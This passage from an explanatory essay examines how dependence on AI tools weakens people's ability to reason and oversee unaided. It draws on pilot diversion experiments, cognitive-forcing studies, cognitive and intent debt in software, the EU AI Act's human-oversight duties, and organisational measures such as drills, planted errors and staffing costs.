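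An outage can show the difference, because people then have to work without the tool. Yao cites a study of a call centre where the AI assistant sometimes went down. During outages, workers who had been using it still handled chats faster than they had before they got it. They may have learned from its suggestions or just gained experience, but using it daily had not left them helpless.

Reluctance to work without AI is still a problem for anyone who wants staff to practise. In an early pilot of Shen and Tamkin's trial, 35 percent of the people assigned to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter did so in the next pilot despite stricter instructions. An employer who runs the drills that Lin and colleagues recommend would have to check that people did them unaided.

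### Code that nobody can explain

*Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues, 2026) defines cognitive debt as the gap between the understanding a person or team has and the understanding their present or future work requires. The size of the debt therefore depends on the work. If one colleague understands the shop's refund code, the rest of the team can manage without understanding it until she leaves or the code needs a repair when she can't be reached.

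*From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (Storey, 2026) describes a team of students building a product for Storey's entrepreneurship course. By the eighth week they were stuck, because simple changes kept breaking other parts of the product. They blamed technical debt, which means untidy code and shortcuts that make software hard to change. When Storey questioned them, nobody could say why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to work together, and they hadn't written the reasons down.

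Storey presents this as an example of what happens when AI speeds up development, but she does not say how much of the code AI had written. The code may also have been untidy, so the case cannot show how much of the delay came from missing understanding. It also concerns a student project that was hard to extend, which is less urgent than a failed live service.

Experienced programmers report something similar. Willison had AI add whole features to some of his projects without reviewing the code. This worked surprisingly well, but he found himself getting lost in his own projects and less able to decide what to do next. He thinks some programs don't need close study. If code only fetches data and displays it in a standard format, a programmer can guess how it works and glance over it to be sure.

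Tavantzis and colleagues reviewed 76 blog posts, articles and other practitioner sources on the subject. The writers reported that debugging and maintenance became harder, and that the debt could grow unnoticed while the software passed its tests. The review cannot show how common the problem is, because the researchers selected sources that discuss it and did not count how often each complaint came up.

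### When there is nothing to recover

Storey writes about understanding that erodes, and the students may well have forgotten some of what they once knew. But where an AI made a decision and nobody asked about it, nobody understood the decision in the first place. The programmer who looks after refunds wrote the oldest parts of the code herself. If one of those fails, she may remember how it works once she starts reading. She has no such memory of the parts that the AI wrote and she only skimmed.

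She does have an advantage over the pilots of Flight 447, who had to work out what had already happened from instruments that showed only the plane's current state. She can still read the code, run it and change one thing at a time. She could also ask an AI to explain it, if the AI is working and she can check the explanation.

The code may not reveal its purpose. Storey uses "intent debt" for missing records of goals and reasons, and warns that those goals and reasons may be difficult or impossible to recover later. Suppose the programmer discovers that the refund code gives the bank thirty seconds to respond. The number might reflect one of the bank's rules, or the AI might have picked it because it is a common choice. If nobody recorded a reason, she can't tell which by studying the code further. She has to call the bank, find out how long a response can take, and decide for the first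 time what the shop should do when it takes longer.

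## Interfaces meant to keep the user reasoning

If something had prompted the programmer who looks after refunds to think about the bank's response times, she might have asked the bank about them before the AI wrote the code. Some designers try to build such prompts into software, or change when the AI helps, so that people keep doing part of the reasoning. One of the few tests of this idea with professionals involved airline pilots who could not land where they had planned.

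### Choosing another airport

A flight diverts when it cannot reach its destination, for example because a passenger falls ill or the airport closes. The pilots then have to compare other airports by weather, runways, fuel and many other factors. On Hapag-Lloyd Flight 3378, from Crete to Hanover, the landing gear did not fully retract, so the aircraft burned extra fuel. The captain passed up nearby Zagreb and tried to reach Vienna, but the aircraft ran out of fuel and crash-landed short of the runway.

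Zhang, Storath and colleagues (2023), in *Resilience Through Appropriation*, showed eight experienced pilots two mock-ups of an aid for choosing a diversion airport. The first asked the pilot for criteria and then ranked the airports. The second ran throughout the flight and marked possible problems, such as a wet runway, without ranking the airports. Five pilots preferred the first and two preferred the second, while five said they would like a combination. The pilots had only watched demonstrations, and the first mock-up had a less cluttered screen, so these preferences do not show which aid would work better.

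In the interviews, pilots said they keep a second plan ready throughout a flight. One said, "I don't like to wait with my planning until the emergency occurs." An aid that appears only in an emergency does not help with this preparation. The pilots also disliked the idea of having to judge the aid's reliability while making a decision, which one said would take more attention than deciding alone.

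### Thirty-two pilots and a closed airport

Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*, built working versions of both aids and tested them with 32 professional pilots in a simulated Airbus A320. Each pilot used one of four versions on a tablet, with eight pilots per version:

- *No AI* showed a table of nearby airports, with their weather, runways and the fuel left on arrival, once an emergency had begun.
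- *Recommendations* showed the same table in an emergency and recommended up to three airports.
- *Continuous support* showed the table throughout the flight and marked possible problems in yellow or red, but recommended nothing.
- *Both* gave continuous support in normal flight and recommendations in an emergency.

The "AI" was a scoring formula that the researchers had tuned by hand. It weighed so many criteria that pilots could not easily tell why an airport scored highly.

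Every pilot faced three emergencies in the same order. In the third, a power cut closed Hamburg airport about an hour before landing, and the aid recommended Hanover, the usual alternative. But other flights bound for Hamburg would also divert to Hanover, which was running out of room. The aid did not account for traffic, and the researchers had told the pilots that it used only the information shown in the table.

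| Version | Chose Hanover without considering traffic | Avoided Hanover because of traffic |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Continuous support | 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Both | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 |

Pilots who received only recommendations overlooked the traffic significantly more often than pilots without AI (*p* = 0.02). The evidence that continuous support is better than recommendations is much weaker. Zhang and colleagues compared each version only with the no-AI version. The same test gives *p* ≈ 0.30 for six pilots against four and 0.16 for six against three, so these differences could easily be due to chance.

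Continuous support could also mislead. It marked Berlin's slightly wet runway in red, and many pilots found the colour hard to ignore even though they thought the runway was fine. One said the red marking was why they had considered Hanover. The pilots also worked alone, and in a real crew of two, the second pilot might have thought of the traffic.

### When preparation helped

Continuous support worked best in the second emergency, when a passenger had a heart attack over the sea between Tenerife and mainland Europe. Many pilots who had used the aid in normal flight had already picked Casablanca in case they needed to land quickly. Six of the eight pilots with both kinds of help used the recommendation to confirm a choice they already favoured, compared with two of the eight who had only recommendations. They also decided 82 seconds sooner on average, though the difference was not quite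 statistically significant (*p* = 0.073). All but one of the 32 pilots chose Casablanca, so any benefit was in speed.

The other emergencies disrupted this preparation. In the first, an engine failed during the climb out of Geneva. By the time the pilots had secured it several minutes later, the aircraft had moved and they had to reassess their options. They had mostly prepared for an emergency that required a quick landing, but when Hamburg closed, they had plenty of time and needed an airport that suited passengers bound for Hamburg.

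Pilots did not decide faster with recommendations alone than with continuous support, apparently because they had to check the recommendations. After the engine failure, they decided faster with each of the three AI versions than with the plain table, by averages of 85 to 119 seconds. But 30 of the 32 pilots said the greatest benefit was having so much information quickly available, which even the plain table provided.

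The tablet worked throughout, so the experiment cannot show what pilots would have known without it. Researchers could test this by blanking the screen when the emergency begins and asking the pilot to choose an airport. Pilots who had used continuous support might do better because they had already looked at their options, or worse if they had relied on the tablet to keep track of them.

### Four patterns applied to a diversion

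Lin and colleagues recommend four patterns for keeping users involved, which they call comprehension-preserving interaction. They did not test these patterns, but the diversion task shows how they might work.

Under *engagement before assistance*, the user states goals, constraints and assumptions before the AI offers much help. After Hamburg closes, the pilot might enter "no hurry, good trains to Hamburg, room to park". The aid has no information about parking, so if the pilot could only choose from the aid's own criteria, the form would leave parking out, as the recommendation does. To fix this, one pilot in the experiment suggested adding a column to the table for pilots to fill in themselves.

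*Structured verification* builds short checks into the work. Before the pilot accepts Hanover, the aid might prompt them to consider what would make it a bad choice, or whether Berlin would be better if Hanover could not take the aircraft for forty minutes. A question about where the other Hamburg flights are going would be more useful, but a designer who had thought of it could have added traffic to the table instead. General questions are therefore more valuable for problems nobody foresaw, though they are easier to answer without thinking.

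In *periodic reconstruction*, the user does some of the work unaided from time to time. During a quiet part of the cruise, the tablet could hide its table and prompt the pilot to say where they would land if a passenger had a heart attack now, and why. It would then show the table again so the pilot could compare it with their answer. Pilots already prepare backup plans, so this should annoy them less than a test unrelated to the flight.

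*Boundary-aware outputs* show what the system cannot evaluate, so that users treat missing evidence as a reason to stop or ask. Beside Hanover, the aid could display "traffic not checked, ask air traffic control". Pilots seem to want this information. Seventeen of the 32 asked what the aid took into account, for example whether the flight time included the approach, while far fewer asked how it weighted its criteria. Six of eight overlooked the traffic despite the general statement they heard before the experiment, so the aid would probably need to show a specific note at the moment of choice.

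### Making people think before they accept advice

*Cognitive forcing* is the best-tested approach related to these patterns. It means designing a system so that people have to think before they accept its suggestion. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reports an influential early experiment, which analysed the choices of 199 people who tried to make meals healthier. They had to replace the ingredient in each meal that had the most carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had fewer.

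Some people had no AI, and some saw its suggestion and explanation at once. Others used one of three forcing designs, which made them click to see the suggestion, make their own choice first, or wait 30 seconds. The simulated AI identified the right ingredient to remove in 75 percent of the meals. The table shows how people did on that part of the task, in percent.

| | No AI | Suggestion at once | Forcing designs |
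|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42 | 56 | 57 |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49 | 8 | 27 |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64 | 48 |

The forcing designs helped people resist bad advice, but when the AI was wrong, people still did much worse with them than with no AI. The designs did not improve overall accuracy, which stayed nearly the same, so people must have gained slightly less from good advice. The averages imply that they chose correctly in about 67 percent of the meals where the AI was right, compared with about 72 percent for people who saw its suggestion at once. Liu's stress test found the same trade-off in other data.

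People rated the forcing designs as more complex but no more mentally demanding. When the advice was wrong, people did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. Buçinca and colleagues did not measure how long decisions took, but the waiting design alone added as much as half a minute to each decision.

Buçinca and colleagues also asked whether the designs mainly helped people who enjoy demanding thinking, a trait called need for cognition. When the AI was wrong, people high in this trait got the whole decision right 11 percent of the time with forcing and 2 percent without it. The others improved only from 3 to 6 percent, which was not statistically significant. The researchers therefore warned that forcing could widen the gap between the two groups. That may be too pessimistic, because the groups improved by similar amounts at finding the right ingredient to remove, from 8 to 29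 percent and from 9 to 26 percent. The people who enjoy demanding thinking were also the ones who liked the forcing designs less than immediate suggestions.

Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke (2025), in *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?*, question whether thinking first goes far enough, because a person who commits to an answer must still make sense of the AI's answer afterwards and may by then be attached to their own. They suggest automating less of the analysis, for example by having the system ask about the user's reasoning, or present evidence for and against several options without choosing one. Their paper is conceptual and has no data, but the diversion experiment provides some evidence for their argument, since continuous support helps while the pilot is still thinking.

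Researchers have also begun to test cognitive forcing with AI that carries out longer tasks. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) applies it to AI-assisted writing and examines trust, over-reliance and perceived critical thinking. Perceived critical thinking is people's own impression of how they thought, which may not match what they can do alone.

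### What remains without the AI

Neither Buçinca and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues tested people later without the AI. Whether a person accepts or rejects a wrong suggestion today doesn't necessarily show whether they are losing the ability to decide alone.

Krzysztof Gajos and Lena Mamykina measured learning in 2022, using a similar task about food. People who saw a recommendation with an explanation made better choices but did not learn, even when they chose first and saw the AI's advice afterwards. People who saw only the explanation, and had to work out the choice themselves, both made better choices and learned. This suggests that what the AI leaves for the person to do may matter more than whether the person answers first. But these were short experiments on people acquiring new knowledge, so they cannot show whether a design would preserve an expert's skill over years.

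In 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each released a learning mode based on a similar idea, which asks questions and gives hints before it gives answers. Anthropic also added a learning style to its programming tool, Claude Code, in which the AI leaves small, marked gaps for the programmer to fill. That would suit the programmer who looks after refunds, especially if one of the gaps was what to do when the bank does not reply. However, she could switch back to the ordinary mode whenever she was in a hurry. Shen and Tamkin's trial used an ordinary assistant, so it does not show whether a learning mode would have prevented the lower quiz scores. A good test would be to repeat the trial with a third group that uses a learning mode.

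### Two proposals for the handover

The designs so far try to keep people thinking while the AI works. Two other proposals concern the moment when a person takes over.

*The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* proposes a "recovery mechanism" that the person starts. The AI stops supplying information, the person has a quiet period to think, and the person then regains full authority. The paper distinguishes attention, which people can redirect within minutes or hours, from competence, which they build or lose over weeks to years. A quiet period can restore only attention. According to the paper, people relearn a lost skill faster than they first learned it, but in an emergency they may not have time to relearn it.

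Silence could also remove information the person needs. A pilot with a dying passenger has no time for a long pause, and without the table would have to collect weather reports and fuel figures from several places. A better design would silence the recommendations and keep the data. The nurse, for example, might switch off the ranking but keep every patient's pulse and blood test results on the screen.

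Under the proposal, responsibility passes to the person only if they have regained the capacity to decide. Otherwise they share it with the system's developers and the organisation that deployed it. This is fairer than blaming the last person to act, but nobody can test a pilot's competence during an emergency, so an employer would have to rely on earlier tests.

The paper describes one practical version, in which a doctor must record a diagnosis before seeing the AI's. This makes the doctor think and produces a continuous record of unaided judgements, so a hospital could notice a decline in skill without separate drills. This record may be the most useful part of the proposal, although doctors who know the AI's answer is coming might put less effort into their own. Experiments on cognitive forcing have tested how answering first affects over-reliance within a session, but nobody has tested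 the full mechanism. The paper says that no intervention has yet been shown to prevent a long-term loss of ability.

*Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2025) develops an idea Herrmann and Albrecht Schmidt first proposed in 2017, that people should be able to step in briefly without shutting the system down or changing it permanently. Some truck drivers, for example, switch off the automatic brake near a motorway entrance because cars merging in front of them trigger it, then forget to switch it back on. Herrmann would give them a button that pauses the brake for a set time and signals when it is active again.

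He arranges interventions in six levels, according to how much planning they require.

| Level | What the person does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pauses the system or rejects a decision | Stops automatic parking until some children have passed |
| 2 | Takes over, or corrects one decision | Drives past a construction site by hand |
| 3 | Changes a rule or limit for the present case | Makes the car go slower through beautiful scenery |
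| 4 | Changes something to see what happens | Avoids a route to find out whether this saves time |
| 5 | Changes how the system will act for a future period | Reduces the garden watering for several days |
| 6 | Changes several connected processes | Delays several household appliances until the sun is out |

Herrmann also requires that people be able to step in without remembering the system's previous state. On the ward, the screen could show that the man in bed 14 was third an hour ago and is thirty-first now, and which values had changed. When the captain of Flight 447 returned to the cockpit, a similar display of the previous two minutes could have shown him the climb he had missed. People would still have to work out what the changes meant, and the captain would have had to do so quickly.

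Automatic resumption can also be dangerous. On Flight 447, the flight director came back on by itself and signaled a climb. Herrmann's interface must make clear when an intervention begins and ends and who is in control, and this would have to work even for a user overloaded with alarms.

No complete interface of this kind exists, and Herrmann derived the six levels from theory rather than experiments. He argues that laboratory tests are difficult because people intervene in exceptional situations that researchers cannot anticipate. That seems too pessimistic, since the space capsule and air traffic experiments created failures that surprised participants. Researchers could use the same method to compare an ordinary off switch with a timed pause.

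The diversion aid already applied this idea in a small way by letting pilots edit the criteria behind its recommendations. Some pilots relaxed the criteria until the aid recommended the airport they favoured, then took this as confirmation. It was weak evidence, because they had produced the result themselves. Another pilot used the control better, thinking further about the choice after failing to get the aid to recommend their preferred airport.

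### How these designs can fail

Lin and colleagues list several ways that prompts meant to make people think can turn into box-ticking, including rote answers. A pilot who has to state a goal on every flight may soon type "nearest suitable airport" without thinking. Lin and colleagues recommend asking selectively and tying each question to the situation. An airline could check whether this works by seeing if pilots' answers differ between a medical emergency and a closed airport.

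When an interface demands too much effort, people skip its checks or avoid the system. Interrupting them only in new, uncertain or important cases would reduce that effort, but it could have failed the pilots, as it could have failed the nurse, because the aid would have treated Hanover as a routine recommendation. Pilots might accept more questions in quiet periods, when answering is easy, than during an emergency.

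Explanations can also persuade people instead of helping them find mistakes. Lin and colleagues want explanations to emphasise assumptions, gaps in the evidence and cases where the system fails. "Hanover meets all your criteria" would have reassured the pilot, while "this assumes that Hanover can take you" gives the pilot something to check by radio. Confident wording and colours can also mislead, and so can warnings, as the red mark on Berlin's runway did. Adding more warnings therefore does not always help.

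Another failure is to give novices and experts identical prompts. A trainee may not know which constraints to state before seeing some options, while an experienced pilot may find the same form a waste of time. Lin and colleagues suggest adjusting the support as people improve, which requires measuring what they can do unaided. Buçinca and colleagues suggest adapting to motivation instead, with stricter designs for people who get less enjoyment from thinking. These approaches could conflict, because an expert may dislike effort and a novice may enjoy it.

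## Organisations and the law: the EU AI Act's duty of human oversight

An interface can prompt a nurse to question a ranking, but her employer decides whether she has time to do so and permission to act on her conclusion. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, is meant to make employers and software companies provide such conditions. For AI systems it classes as high-risk, it requires oversight by competent people who can intervene. It does not require anyone to check that these people could still do the reasoning without the system.

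### Which systems, and from when

The Act separates *providers*, the companies that develop a system and put it on the market, from *deployers*, the organisations that use it. Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them (Article 14), and deployers must choose suitable people to do so (Article 26).

Neither duty applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, left the wording of both articles unchanged but postponed them, partly because technical standards were late. The new dates also appear in the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*:

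- 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, such as medical devices

The software on the hospital ward would probably count as a medical device, so the later date would apply. If it was already on the market before that date, the duties would cover it only if its design later changed significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The Commission can also relax Article 14, but not Article 26, for medical devices and some other products if the laws on those products protect people equally well.

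Aircraft have their own rules, and regulators only have to take Article 14 into account when they write new aircraft rules for AI. An AI assistant that writes refund code for a shop would probably not be high-risk.

### What the system must enable

The European Commission's *Article 14* page, which gives the amended text, lists five things that a high-risk system must enable its supervisor to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The table compares them with the three capacities that Lin and colleagues require.

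| The supervisor must be able to | Verification | Reconstruction | Boundary awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and detect and address anomalies | Partly covered | Implied | Covered |
| Stay aware of automation bias | Implied | – | – |
| Interpret the output correctly | Partly covered | – | Implied |
| Ignore, override or reverse the output | Implied | Implied | Covered |
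| Intervene or stop the system safely | – | Implied | Covered |

The requirement on detecting anomalies comes closest to what the nurse needed. A provider whose software concealed missing blood tests would struggle to argue that it met this requirement. Still, a person can notice that a system is behaving oddly without knowing which of its answers are wrong.

The requirement on automation bias is weaker because it covers only awareness. Many students in the space capsule experiment accepted a wrong diagnosis even though they had been warned to check.

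A supervisor can also interpret an output correctly and still be misled by it. A nurse may see that the man in bed 14 is thirty-first on the list and correctly take this to mean that his estimated risk is low, even though he is very ill.

The last two requirements are mainly about the power to override or stop the system. A nurse who overrides the list must order the patients some other way, but the Act does not require that she be able to. Under Article 14, stopping a system must bring it to a halt "in a safe state". This makes sense for a robot arm, but when a ward's ranking system stops, someone must still decide which of forty patients the only doctor should see first.

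Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a street camera against a list of wanted people. Deployers may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. This is the only part of the article that requires people to check every result, but EU or national lawmakers can waive the second check for police, migration, border and asylum authorities if they consider it disproportionate.

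### What the employer must provide

The European Commission's *Article 26* page states that deployers must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Authority would help a nurse who understands the fault but works in a hospital where only a manager may override the ranking. Support could include time for checking, although the article does not mention time.

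A hospital might read "competence" narrowly and send its nurses on a two-hour course about the software. A regulator could argue that a nurse who cannot rank ten patients from paper charts is not competent to oversee a program that ranks forty. The regulator's reading is reasonable because the article lists competence separately from training. The Commission has to publish guidelines on both articles and could settle the question in them.

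Lawmakers have, by contrast, relaxed a related duty. Article 4 used to require organisations to ensure that their staff had enough "AI literacy", meaning the knowledge to use AI sensibly. Since July 2026 organisations have only had to support its development, without guaranteeing that any individual reaches a particular level. The European Parliament and Council reasoned that the stricter duty did not suit every organisation and put an extra burden on small ones.

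Providers must produce technical documents to demonstrate that a system complies, but neither Article 14 nor Article 26 requires comparable evidence that the people who oversee it can still reason unaided. Lin and colleagues say that their threshold is not a regulatory proposal, yet their research agenda goes further than the Act by asking for policies that require "demonstrable evidence" that oversight is mentally feasible.

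The Act does more for people who challenge a decision afterwards. Deployers must keep any automatically generated logs they control for at least six months. If the family of the man in bed 14 complained within that time, the hospital could probably find out what the software had received that night, but after eight months the logs might be gone. Deployers must also suspend a system when they have reason to think using it as instructed could create a serious risk.

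### An unfinished standard

Technical standards could make these duties more exact. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that harmonised standards translate legal requirements into technical specifications, which providers can use to show that they comply. DIN, the German standards body, published the relevant draft, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), on 7 August 2026 as its edition of a European text on human oversight. The public could comment until 7 October.

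According to DIN, the standard is mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. Such a standard can set requirements for screens, warnings and instructions, but the hospital decides how often its nurses practise.

CEN and CENELEC (2025), the European standards bodies responsible, have also created a faster route for AI standards. They skip the formal vote if the public consultation has a positive outcome, and deal with any comments in the next version. If the oversight standard takes this route, any proposal for unaided tests made during the consultation would have to wait until the second edition.

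### Supervisors who could not use their power

Some organisations have given people the right to override a system but made that right hard to use. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a paper by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), describes several cases. In one, Polish job centres used an algorithm from 2014 to 2019 to sort unemployed people into three groups that received different amounts of help. Advisers could override the result, but they had heavy workloads and too little training, and some managers discouraged or forbade overrides.

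In Australia's Robodebt scheme, staff had to review automated debt notices sent to people on welfare. Performance targets rewarded the number of notices, and many went out without a proper review. The staff may have understood the cases well enough to find mistakes. If so, the problem was how their employer measured their work, and a test of what they could do without the system would not have revealed it.

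The EDPS also describes an experiment by the Commission's research centre with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending. Some received recommendations from an AI designed to reduce bias, and others received them from an AI that was not designed to do so. The professionals were no more inclined to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests before fairness.

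The paper, which is not a legal interpretation of the Act, recommends giving supervisors enough time, training them on examples of the system's mistakes, and having outsiders audit their work. One such audit found that Spanish police followed an algorithm's assessment of domestic violence risk in 95 percent of cases. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often the algorithm was right. Auditors would learn more by looking separately at the cases it got wrong, as Liu's stress test does. The EDPS wants standard measures of how well oversight works. These could supply some of the evidence that the Act does not require.

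### Time, incentives and practice

Lin and colleagues argue that if an employer values only speed, staff will do as little checking as they can, however good the interface is. They want employers to:

- allow time for checking
- count time spent on reconstruction and escalation as good performance
- run regular drills without AI, and have people demonstrate the reasoning a role requires before they take responsibility for it
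- keep written reasons for decisions, so that a team doesn't lose its shared understanding

On the ward, a nurse might write "moved bed 14 up: looks grey, no blood results since six". That note would help the next shift and, later, the family. A reason copied from the software would be much less useful, because it would only repeat what the software had already recorded.

In an August 2026 paper, Mitchell and colleagues apply similar ideas to people who supervise AI agents. An agent may ask for approval so often that its supervisor stops paying close attention to what they are approving. The paper argues that supervising agents wears down people's alertness and critical judgement as well as the skills Bainbridge wrote about. Much of the evidence comes from older automation, other uses of AI and people's own accounts, so it does not show how quickly this happens.

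The table lists some of the paper's proposals for organisations, with a possible weakness of each.

| Proposal | What the organisation does | Possible weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided practice | Has staff regularly do the underlying task without AI | Some people use AI anyway |
| Rotation and shifts | Limits how long one person supervises | The next person has to catch up on what has happened |
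| Planted errors | Adds known mistakes to the output to see whether the supervisor catches them | Someone might act on one |
| Separate roles | Keeps approval away from people who benefit from the output | The reviewer may know less about the work |
| Better incentives | Drops output targets and rewards careful checking | Staff may aim for the measure instead of the checking |

The captain of Flight 447 had trouble catching up when he returned from his rest. The Polish colonoscopy results suggest that switching between assisted and unassisted work may not preserve skill.

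Planted errors are among the more promising proposals because they test people while the system is running. Airport security already uses them. The EDPS describes software that inserts fictional threats into X-ray images at unpredictable times and tells screeners at once whether they caught them. A hospital could add an invented patient with alarming test results near the bottom of the list, as long as the software revealed the test before the doctor left to see the patient.

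Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a missed error could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. They also suggest tracking whether people spend less time on each review while approving just as much. They acknowledge that this monitoring is workplace surveillance and that an employer could later use the data to judge staff. If nurses expected that, they would have good reason to resist the tests.

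### When a supervisor cannot keep enough understanding

Suppose the hospital runs its first drill and finds that most of its night nurses can no longer rank the patients on a ward. Lin and colleagues argue that a person's responsibility should match their ability to check and intervene, and that an organisation in this position has three options.

It can redesign the interaction, for example by having the nurse pick the ten sickest patients before the software shows its list. It can change her role so that she notices problems and calls for help, while a second person reviews any large change in the ranking. Or it can reassign the responsibility to a team with intensive-care experience that covers several wards.

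This list should also include not using the system. The EDPS argues that authorities should prohibit systems that violate the law or fundamental rights, instead of relying on a person to correct each decision. But on the ward, withdrawing the software at once would leave the ranking to nurses who had just failed the drill, so the hospital would first have to retrain them or bring in other staff.

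If responsibility moves away from supervisors, a nurse could avoid blame by letting her skills lapse. Lin and colleagues partly address this by still requiring users to verify, question and escalate as far as their working conditions allow. The EDPS is more worried that supervisors will be made scapegoats. After a missed alert, it wants investigators to ask why the system produced so many alerts and why the procedures were inadequate before they blame the person on duty.

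Article 26 partly supports this approach, because it makes the deployer responsible for choosing competent people. Once it applies, a hospital that knowingly left the ranking to a nurse who could not oversee it would probably be in breach, even if she made no mistake. But the article does not set out what to do when no suitable person is available.

### The case for relying less on individual supervisors

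Perhaps organisations should expect less of one person. In a 2022 article on government algorithms, Ben Green argued that people mostly cannot provide the oversight that policies expect of them, and that requiring it makes faulty algorithms look safe. He proposed requiring public bodies to justify using an algorithm, and to show evidence that the planned oversight works, before adopting it. The EDPS, which cites Green, also recommends public evaluation and approval before deployment.

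Experiments give this view considerable support. In the vehicle experiments, people often accepted wrong plans even with the evidence in front of them. On the ward, a well-trained nurse would probably have been less reliable than a simple rule that takes patients with missing blood tests out of the ranking and puts them on a separate list for the doctor. An engineer has to write this rule only once, and it works equally well at any hour. Individuals also find it hard to notice a slow decline in accuracy or to respond to a fault that develops within seconds.

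Collective review could catch some of the remaining errors. If two reviewers each missed a third of a system's mistakes, and their misses were unrelated, only one mistake in nine would get past both. But people who read the same misleading screen tend to make the same error, so the share that both miss would probably lie between one in nine and one in three. The EDPS suggests reducing this overlap by having reviewers work without knowing each other's decisions.

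The paper also summarises a proposal by the researcher Johann Laux to design oversight on the assumption that supervisors may be wrong or biased. Organisations would limit supervisors' terms, have several people decide together and publish the results of oversight tests.

The Act permits much of this. Under Article 14, human oversight is meant particularly for risks that remain after a provider has met the other requirements. Providers can build safeguards into the system, but they cannot use them to replace human oversight altogether.

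However, automatic safeguards work only for failures that someone foresaw. The developers had chosen to replace missing blood test results with normal values, and the rule about missing tests looks obvious only in hindsight. Reviewing a sample of decisions afterwards would come too late to help the man in bed 14, and might not include his case. Collective review can also repeat an organisation's biases, as the recruitment and lending experiment suggests. The people who write the safeguards or review the results still need to understand the task.

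This shows that an organisation needs some people who can reason without the system, but not that every supervisor has to be one of them. A hospital might manage with one person each night who can rank a ward's patients from their charts, provided every ward can reach that person within minutes. It could use automatic checks to catch missing data and regular reviews to catch slow decline. The person on call would then handle blank screens and faults that nobody had planned for.

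### What drills and staffing might cost

Neither Lin and colleagues nor Mitchell and colleagues estimate what their proposals would cost. A rough calculation with invented figures shows how much the options can differ. Suppose 20 nurses take turns running the ward at night. Each does a half-hour drill using old patient records every month, and someone spends two hours a month preparing and marking the drills.

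| Measure | Hours of work a year |
|---|---|
| Monthly drills, including preparation | 144 |
| Two minutes spent checking each hourly list | 292 |
| A second qualified nurse on every ten-hour night shift | 3,650 |

The second nurse takes about 25 times as many hours as the drills. If five wards shared her, each would need to pay for 730 hours, but she might be busy elsewhere when the software failed. The table also leaves out the time that checking the list takes away from patient care.

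The software might free some of this time. If it saves five minutes on each hourly list, it would save 730 hours a year, enough for the drills and the checks but not for any of the second nurse's hours as well. Whether the second nurse is worth the extra money depends on how often the ranking fails, how much harm those failures do and how many of them she would catch. The hospital could use planted errors to estimate how many she would catch before it hired her.
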